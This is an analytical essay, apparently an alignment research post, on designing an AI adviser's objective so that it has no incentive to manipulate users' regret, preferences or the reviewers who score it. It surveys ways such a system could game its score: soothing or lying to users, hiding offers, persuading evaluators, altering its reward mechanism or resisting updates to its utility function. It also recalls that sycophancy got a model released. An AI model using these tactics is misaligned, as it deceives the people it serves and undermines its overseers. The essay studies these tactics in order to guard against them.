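U_x(s → a → s′) = v_x(M).

M is the mental state that person x has when considering the transition. It depends on sensations from her body (B), her past experience (P) and what she perceives around her (E). The function v_x turns that mental state into a number. For example, Ana might watch a film in which the adviser gambles, loses and then persuades her not to mind. She is calm by the end of the film, but the score comes from the Ana who is watching, who may find the whole thing disgusting.

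Part of this objection depends on how "outcome" is defined. If the description of an outcome includes everything that led to it, an objective can penalize killing and deception without consulting anyone's feelings. Aliman and Kester have a stronger point if nobody can list every horror in advance, because a person who watches the film can react to something the list left out.

The formula depends on the judge's mental state, and a stand-in removes that dependence. If the adviser loses 3,000 points whenever Ana ends up with nothing after refusing a sure sum, her disgust at a plan can't change the deduction. But her feelings would still count if her reaction to the film set the size of the deduction. The later version of the theory, in *Moral programming* (Aliman and Kester, 2022), allows for this by letting users decide whether to include details about the person judging.

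### Does the person judge before or after?

Whether the formula gives a system a reason to alter people's minds depends on when they assign the score. Aliman and Kester assume that B, P and E stay fixed while a person assigns it, and they have people watch films of possible futures before the system acts. On that reading, a person scores each future by the preferences she has before the AI acts, so the system can't improve its score by changing her.

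Hibbard (2014) arrived at the same answer in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested rewarding AI for signs of happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, but later saw that an AI might alter people to produce those signs. In the revised plan, the AI simulates a possible future, and a model of each person as they are now explores it and rates it from 0 to 1. If surgery would make people rate a ruined world at 0.9, but people today rate it at 0.1, its score is 0.1. Only the ratings of people alive at the start count, so creating people who are easy to please doesn't raise the score. Anyone who dies counts as 0 instead of dropping out of the average, so killing dissatisfied people doesn't raise it either.

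These ratings go out of date. Aliman and Kester would update the function at regular intervals, as elections do, and Hibbard asks whether we would want our world run by the prejudices of past centuries. But each update gives the system something new to influence. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) examines a similar problem, in which an agent can change its own utility function:

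| How the agent plans | Effect on its attitude to change |
|---|---|
| It scores the future by the function it will have then | It gains by changing the function |
| It scores the future by its present function and foresees acting on a new one | It resists the change |
| It scores the future by its present function and doesn't foresee acting on a new one | It is indifferent, and may damage itself |

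The same reasoning applies when the function comes from a yearly vote. Suppose people rate a plan at 40 this year, but a campaign by the system would make them rate it at 90 next year. A system that scores next year's results by next year's ratings gains 50 from the campaign. A system that keeps using this year's ratings gains nothing from it, but may still have an incentive to stop people from changing their minds, since a new function would make it abandon plans that score well now. Hibbard recognises that an agent might even remove the updates from its own design. To avoid both incentives, the system would have to plan as if no update were coming, and it could still sway the vote by accident.

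Other parts of Aliman and Kester's proposal are less safe. They would check a system after release by tracking people's satisfaction with it over time, but by then it may already have changed those people. Since nobody can watch a film of every possible plan, they also suggest an approximation in which each person divides a total weight of 1 among measurable parameters, including emotional ones. If Ana gives calm a weight of 0.3, the adviser can raise its score by soothing her, and she can't use the weights to object to how it does so.

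Even the films can go wrong if they are too realistic. Because people predict their own reactions badly, Aliman and Kester, in *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, propose letting them experience future events in the first person and adding up how pleasant each moment feels. Suppose Ana lives through a ten-minute simulation of losing the gamble, and the first minute feels like −5. If the adviser then soothes her, the other nine minutes feel like +3 each and the total is 22. If it leaves her alone, they feel like −1 each and the total is −14. Soothing scores higher, even if she would have objected to a written description of the same events.

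### Distress that a stand-in leaves out

The welfare argument for keeping feelings is that regret and a sense of injustice are unpleasant, and a stand-in gives that no weight. Suppose that after a loss, a truthful explanation would lower Ana's regret from 3,000 to 500 but take one point off the adviser's score. An adviser scored on forgone outcomes or good reasons will not give the explanation. Or suppose Abbie loses a fair coin toss and wrongly believes that someone rigged it. The household assistant could reassure her in a minute, but it has no reason to if it is scored on an allocation metric.

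Hibbard's further reason for relying on people's own assessments is that an objective measure of well-being depends on rules, and possibly on other people's judgements, which can be ambiguous or corrupt. If a designer's rule leaves out Ana's loyalty to a friend, her unhappiness may be the only sign of the mistake.

Some philosophers hold that a person's well-being depends only on how her life feels to her. On this view, comforting Ana with a lie is as good for her as comforting her with the truth, if she never finds out and the lie doesn't otherwise affect her feelings. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine. Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once inside, you don't remember plugging in. If only feelings matter, you should plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's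 *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in one study didn't want to, as did 71% in another that used a shorter description. A natural explanation is that people want to do these things, not only to feel as if they had.

It's unclear how much weight these answers deserve. In the study that reported the 84% figure, about a third of those who refused seemed to ignore the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) describes how defenders of the view that only pleasure matters cite results from other versions of the story, which suggest that the preference for reality isn't widespread.

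Even if everyone refused to enter the experience machine, this would show only that feelings aren't the whole of well-being. Someone who wouldn't trade her real life for a pleasant illusion can still want to suffer less in that life. The thought experiment therefore counts against an objective made up entirely of feelings, but it doesn't support leaving them out.

A middle position is that feelings count when they fit the facts. Aliman and Kester quote the psychologists Ed Diener and Robert Biswas-Diener: "people need to be happy for the right reasons". On this view, Abbie is better off if she learns that the toss was fair, but someone who lost a rigged toss is no better off if a false story cheers her up.

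### What regret is for

Regret may also be useful. In *Attention and Regret*, Vaeth (2026) asks which emotions would best make a person think carefully before deciding. In the model, a parent wants a child to pay more attention than the child would choose to. The parent can see the child's choice and its result, but not how hard the child thought, so praise and blame can depend only on results. The child eventually comes to feel that praise and blame without the parent. Vaeth proves that when two options look equally good beforehand, the best emotions for this purpose are regret and rejoicing, of the kind Bell, Loomes and Sugden described. These emotions depend on the gap between the two results, which also determines how much attention the decision deserved.

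In the model, the probability of choosing the better option is

e^(βS/λ) / (1 + e^(βS/λ)),

where S is the gap between the options including any regret and rejoicing, λ is how hard it is to find out which is better, and β is how much the person cares about results compared with what the parent would like. Suppose one of two investments will pay Ana 3,000 more than the other, β is 0.5 and λ is 1,000. Without regret or rejoicing, she picks the better one 82% of the time. If those emotions double the gap to 6,000, she picks it 95% of the time. If she expects her adviser to soothe her after a mistake, and this lowers the gap to 4,000, the figure falls to 88%, which costs her about 215 on average.

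Vaeth cites two studies that support the idea that regret improves decisions. Jochen Reb found that people took longer to decide and gathered more information when the experiment made regret more salient. Another study found that patients who felt no regret because of damage to part of the brain's frontal lobe made worse decisions, although their thinking was otherwise intact. But a proof that regret would be the best tool for a parent doesn't show that people have it for that reason. Vaeth also treats emotions purely as tools, so the model includes the benefits of regret but not how bad it feels.

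If the model is roughly right, soothing Ana after one decision may make her think less carefully about the next, including whether to keep the adviser. Leaving regret out of the objective also affects her. An adviser scored on a stand-in has no reason to tell her what the rejected options paid, and if she never expects to find out, she has less regret to anticipate. Telling her everything has a drawback too, because in the model regret draws disproportionate attention to the highest-stakes decisions. The designer should therefore decide what feedback she gets, instead of leaving that to the adviser.

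### Compromises

One compromise is to record feelings as a warning sign without rewarding the adviser for them. If Ana feels strong regret when the stand-in shows nothing wrong, the stand-in may have missed something she cares about. If she has lost a guaranteed 3,000 and feels nothing, the adviser may have soothed her or hidden the offer. The adviser still has no incentive to comfort her, so someone else has to do that.

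The record can also become a reward by accident. Suppose a company trains ten versions of the adviser. Nine leave clients with an average regret of 600, while the tenth happens to soothe them and leaves an average of 100. If the company keeps the version with the lowest regret, it selects the soothing one, even though none of the versions had regret in its objective. Early users' approval helped get the sycophantic version of GPT-4o released in much the same way. To avoid this, the company has to investigate what causes regret without using the figures to choose between versions, which is slower and requires restraint.

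Another compromise is to deduct the regret Ana would have felt if the adviser had neither soothed her nor hidden anything. This uses her own sensitivity to regret, and it leads the adviser to take the sure sum. But her actual feelings still don't affect the score, so after a loss the adviser scores the same for a kind explanation as for a cruel one that doubles her regret. The compromise therefore doesn't answer the welfare argument, which was about real distress.

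The designer could also count only warranted feelings. Suppose the facts warrant 3,000 of regret after a loss, but Ana feels 4,500 because she thinks the sure offer was larger than it was. The obvious rule deducts what she feels, up to the warranted amount. A stricter rule deducts what she feels, but never less than the warranted amount.

| What the adviser does after the loss | Regret Ana feels | Deduction under the obvious rule | Deduction under the stricter rule |
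|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 4,500 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Corrects her mistake | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Soothes her | 500 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Hides the sure offer | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |

The obvious rule rewards the adviser for removing regret that Ana has good reason to feel and gives it nothing for correcting her mistake. The stricter rule rewards the correction but gives nothing extra for soothing her further or hiding the offer. Under this rule the gamble scores at most 2,600, so the adviser takes the sure sum.

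The stricter rule requires someone to decide how much regret is warranted, which is as hard as deciding which reasons are good. The adviser could also lower her regret from 4,500 to 3,000 by lying. Once her regret reaches 3,000, the adviser has no reason to comfort her, however much she is suffering.

The designer could give the adviser a reason to comfort Ana by deducting 3,000 for the lost sure sum plus a tenth of whatever regret she feels. If her regret would be 3,000 without comfort, reducing it to 500 raises the gamble's average score by 50, and hiding the offer raises it by 60. The gamble still scores no more than 2,600, so neither tactic changes the advice here. They could change a decision only between options whose scores are within 60 points of each other. But the adviser will comfort Ana only if doing so takes less than 250 points off its score per loss, and it gets the same reward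 for a lie that works equally well. A larger weight on regret would make comforting her worthwhile in more cases, but would also increase the reward for lying.

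## Manipulation that no stand-in rules out

A stand-in gives Ana's adviser no reward for comforting her, honestly or dishonestly, because comfort doesn't change the facts. But someone still has to find out the facts and turn them into a score, and the adviser may be able to influence whoever does that.

### Someone has to do the scoring

Suppose the designer deducts 3,000 points whenever Ana ends up with nothing after the adviser refused a sure sum, and a reviewer checks whether this happened. The causal diagram then has two paths through the reviewer:

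- decision → what happened → reviewer's belief → score
- decision → what the adviser says → reviewer's belief → score

The adviser can still affect its score through what it says, now by influencing the reviewer's judgment instead of Ana's regret. Any stand-in can be open to this kind of influence, because someone has to decide what a rejected job would have paid, whether a reason was good, which applicants were qualified, or what Ana meant when she described her preferences. Using an AI model as the reviewer doesn't remove the problem, because a misleading report can fool a model too.

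The designer can't remove the reviewer's beliefs from every path, because a reviewer whose beliefs didn't depend on the decision couldn't judge it. A control incentive over those beliefs is therefore always possible under the path test. The incentive is harmless if the decision affects the beliefs only through the actual outcome, because the adviser can then improve the reviewer's opinion only by improving that outcome.

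Adding reviewers makes persuasion harder but doesn't rule it out. If the adviser can talk one reviewer out of the 3,000-point deduction with probability p, the gamble averages 3,200 − 600 × (1 − p), which is more than the guaranteed 3,000 when p is above two thirds. If a second reviewer must also agree, and the chances of persuading each are independent, p has to be above 82%. But if both reviewers are copies of the same model, an argument that fools one will probably fool the other, and the threshold stays close to two thirds.

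### Records and evaluators out of reach

Fixed records can prevent this kind of manipulation. If the sellers list their offers and odds before the adviser acts, the bank reports what Ana received, and a simple program calculates the deduction, the adviser has nobody to persuade. This works only if the adviser can't edit the records or the program. Farquhar and colleagues call a reward "unenforceable" when a system can alter the mechanism that computes it, because the altered mechanism might no longer penalize the alteration. Records also can't settle some questions, such as whether loyalty to a friend was a good reason to invest.

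When scoring requires judgement, the designer can try to prevent the adviser from influencing the evaluator. One method that Farquhar and colleagues discuss is to build a model of a person's preferences, freeze it and use it to score the system. The adviser can't change a frozen model's standards, but it can still distort the scores if it writes the report that the model evaluates, so the evidence also has to come from a source other than the adviser.

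In another method, decoupled approval, the reviewer scores a separately drawn action instead of the one the system took. Suppose during training the adviser flatters the reviewer half the time and reports honestly the other half, and flattery makes the reviewer add 100 points to the next score. Ordinarily those points go to the flattery, so training makes it more common. With decoupled approval, the scored action is equally likely to be flattery or an honest report, so both receive the extra points equally often and flattery gains no advantage. The drawback is that the reviewer can't see the results of the action being scored, because the adviser didn't take it.

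Ana would probably be safest with a reviewer who applies a standard fixed in advance, gets all the evidence from the sellers and the bank, and never hears from the adviser. But that reviewer would miss any good reason that only the adviser could explain.

### Influence without an incentive

An evaluator that nobody can influence removes only the adviser's incentive to change Ana's mind. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this protects her only if her state of mind is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Without an incentive, a system has no reason to look for those places, but this gives Ana little protection if her state of mind is easily changed by accident.

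Stability is hard to prove. A single harmful accident can disprove it, but anything that deliberate action can damage is unsafe under some behaviour, so any claim of stability depends on what the system is likely to do. Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume that political views are stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also describe how this assumption could fail. A system that only tries to interest someone will radicalise them if the content they find most interesting also happens to have that effect.

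In the simulated recommender, users' tastes drifted faster when they saw the same topic more often. This happened when the recommendations were accurate, so accuracy was itself a cause of the drift. A rival method at first slowed the system's learning, which also slowed the drift. Later it made the recommendations more accurate, and the drift ended up larger.

Something similar could happen to Ana. Suppose her adviser's score depends only on her money, and each year it chooses between two funds. One grows steadily and averages 3,200, while the other often loses money but averages 3,300. The adviser picks the second fund for the extra 100. After Ana has watched losses come and go for several years, a loss that would once have caused her 3,000 of regret causes 800. The adviser had no incentive to reduce her regret, because its score would have been the same if her feelings had never changed.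 But if funds with frequent losses usually pay more, the adviser will keep choosing them, and Ana will mind losses less and less.

Ana may be glad of the change or horrified by it. Either way, a designer who checked only for incentives would find nothing wrong. To detect the change, someone would have to compare her with similar savers who don't use the adviser.

### When the correction fails

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows that correlation can also defeat a method designed to remove an incentive. In the paper's example, a game company wants new players to buy expensive weapons, so it matches a new player against an expert who uses an expensive mace. The player loses, wrongly concludes that the mace is better than a cheaper sword, and buys a mace. To remove the incentive to mislead her, the designer has the system predict what she would buy if her opinion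 of the weapons hadn't changed.

But the match also teaches her how to fight with a mace. Her opinion and her skill always change together, so the system has no data on the case it has to predict, where one changes without the other.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's opinion | Weapon she learns to use | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | The weapons are equally good | Sword | Cheap sword |
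| Mace | The mace is better | Mace | Expensive mace |
| Mace, with her original opinion put back | The weapons are equally good | Mace | Never observed |

Two theories fit the data perfectly. If the system has learned that opinions determine purchases, it predicts a cheap sword in the last row and gains nothing from misleading her. If it has learned that skill determines purchases, it predicts an expensive mace and keeps choosing the same opponent despite the designer's change.

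More data may not solve this. A few real players might fit the last row, but they could be unusual, like an artist who buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of everyone on those few players. An adviser that taught clients about risky investments while making them fonder of risk would have the same gap in its data.

In the comments on *Counterfactual control incentives*, researchers who had developed the idea of control incentives agreed that removing a control incentive doesn't protect a variable from influence, and they called the remaining influence a side effect. The reply was that the problem is "more dangerous than that", because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose. That seems right about the mace, since the uncorrected system would have chosen the same opponent.

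Removing the incentive can still do a lot of good. Another comment describes a website that suggests five posts, one at a time, to a reader who leaves as soon as one doesn't appeal. The reader has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. The chance for the first panda post is only 40%, but clicking on it makes the reader so fond of pandas that they click on all the others. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average, against 0.97 for five cat posts, so an ordinary system shows pandas. A system that predicts clicks from the reader's original tastes predicts only 0.66 for the panda posts, so it shows cats. But if every available post changes the reader's opinions, the system will change them whichever posts it picks.

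### Is there an exact line between counsel and manipulation?

A designer could instead forbid manipulation directly, whether or not the system has an incentive for it, but this requires a definition of manipulation. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviews the candidates and finds none suitable for building into an AI with motivations loosely modelled on those of the human brain. Such a definition would have to remain reliable even when a very capable system had other goals that conflicted with it.

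Byrnes thinks people ordinarily identify manipulation by asking whose free will an action came from. If Bob lies about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back to Bob. But this treats free choices as uncaused, when even Ahmed's deepest desires depend on his biology and surroundings. The better a system can predict him, the less sense it makes to ask which of his choices are really his own. Whether people call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also tends to depend on whether they like it.

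One commenter replied that we can describe Bob's lie without mentioning free will, since Bob gave Ahmed a false belief that led him to serve Bob's preferences. That description works for lies and for half-truths that create false beliefs, but it is less helpful when someone changes what a person wants by telling them true things.

**Comparing with inaction.** Max Harms, who works on AI that people can correct, suggested penalizing an AI for any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. He offered this as a stopgap and admitted it would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the penalty was worse than that, because plain facts can change what people want.

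Harms replied that the penalty should apply to terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, not to plans. An AI could tell someone that a shop was closed, which would change their plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs suffering. Byrnes conceded that the original objection might be overstated, but still knew of no way to give an AI a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

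The reply explains why much ordinary advice isn't manipulation, but it is hard to apply to regret. Suppose the adviser truthfully tells Ana that most people get over a loss like hers within a month. If she takes this as a forecast, it changes only her plans. If it makes losing bother her less, it changes her values. The same sentence could do both. Comparing her values with what they would have been had the adviser done nothing also works poorly when someone else is trying to influence her. If a swindler would have given her a taste for gambling, an adviser that protects her makes her values differ from what they would have been without it.

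Byrnes also considers comparing a person's views with what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Counsel would move the person towards that conclusion, and manipulation would move them away from it. But reflection might not lead to a single answer, and Byrnes has no idea how to train an AI to aim for what it would lead to.

**Indifference to what people end up wanting.** An AI could provide relevant information without trying to bring about any particular desire. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well but would make the AI a bad teacher. To explain something new and difficult, the AI has to notice where people are confused and keep trying until they understand. That means trying to bring about particular beliefs, which are closely tied to desires.

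A commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence, but not to reach a particular conclusion. Another would let the AI influence beliefs mainly on questions people had asked, without considering what they would do as a result. A designer could reward Ana's adviser if she can correctly state the odds, the sure offer and what she stands to lose, whichever option she then picks. This seems the most promising of the proposals for an adviser, though whoever chooses the questions can still steer her. It also doesn't guarantee that the adviser is right, since, as a third commenter noted, a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand.

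**Limiting impact.** Changing someone's goals can have unusually large effects, so a general limit on a system's impact might prevent it. Byrnes objects that good advice can have large effects too. If Ana's bank is about to fail, telling her would change her plans completely, while making her slightly more relaxed each month about losing money would change very little at first. A limit on impact could block the warning but allow the slow change.

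### Can people draw the line themselves?

A designer could give up on defining manipulation and have the AI learn which kinds of influence people approve of. Byrnes worries that an AI with strong goals of its own could gradually shift people's standards until they approved of actions that served those goals.

One commenter thought human judgement would still give decent results if people told the AI not to do anything they would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases. Another replied that an AI that likes pink ponies might promote them in a way that a person would have called manipulation if told about it in advance, but wouldn't during the conversation. The first commenter answered that a person persuaded by an honest AI to want ponies probably does like them, and can object whenever the AI reports what it is doing. The second thought the AI might steer people away from asking.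 This is the evaluator problem again, because the person judging the influence is also its target. An outsider who never talks to the AI would be a safer judge, though even outsiders' standards can shift if the whole society uses it.

Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that people should endorse their own future opinions, with obvious exceptions such as opinions formed when drunk or exhausted. In a reply to Byrnes, Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if it respects this principle, and thinks legitimacy gives an AI a better target than avoiding "manipulation". Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. Ana could likewise accept in advance any change that came from learning the payouts, and reject any that came from a conversation late at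 night after a loss. But what makes a change legitimate is still an open question, and the answer may be as complicated as human values.

John Wentworth is more hopeful that an exact definition exists. Wentworth argues that a general intelligence probably works by splitting problems into smaller ones and passing them to different parts of itself. If those parts kept overwriting one another's goals, it couldn't solve anything complicated, so a capable AI must already contain some form of non-manipulation. Byrnes doubts that human minds have such separate parts, and thinks people simply keep the larger goal in view while working on a smaller one. Wentworth replies that people often lose sight of the larger goal. Even if Wentworth is right, we would still need to find the definition.

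The more the adviser gains by getting round a definition, the more exact the definition needs to be. If the objective still rewards lower regret, an adviser that can't lie will look for whatever the ban failed to cover, such as a carefully selected set of true statements. With a stand-in and a reviewer it can't influence, it gains nothing by looking, so even a rough rule might be enough. The designer can also make the rule strict. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet higher standards against deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. Ana would miss some good advice under a strict rule, but she could get that advice from a person.

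### The stand-ins compared

Each stand-in removes one way for a system to raise its score by manipulating someone's current feelings or preferences. Under all of them, the system can still manipulate the evaluator unless the designer prevents this separately, and none prevents side effects on people's minds. The table lists the other main forms of manipulation that remain possible, with evidence that could reveal whether a system is using them.

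| Stand-in | Path it cuts | Paths it leaves | Evidence that would reveal gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgone-outcome comparison | What the adviser says → felt regret → score | Changing which options count as forgone; misestimating or spoiling what they would have paid | A list of options that someone else made beforehand; payouts reported by the sellers |
| Decision justifiability | What the adviser says to the client → how justified she feels → score | Leaving facts out of the file; not looking for inconvenient information; choosing what is easy to defend | A second review using independently gathered facts; a search for reports the adviser could have read; clients' actual results |
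| Allocation metric | Explanation → perceived fairness → score | Deterring applicants; redrawing groups; changing who counts as qualified | Rates among everyone eligible to apply; results for groups fixed in advance; repayment by a random sample of people the lender would have refused |
| Pre-intervention standpoint | Later influence → current preferences → score | Leading questions when recording preferences; influence before the record | Answers collected by someone else before any contact; a comparison with similar people who never used the system |
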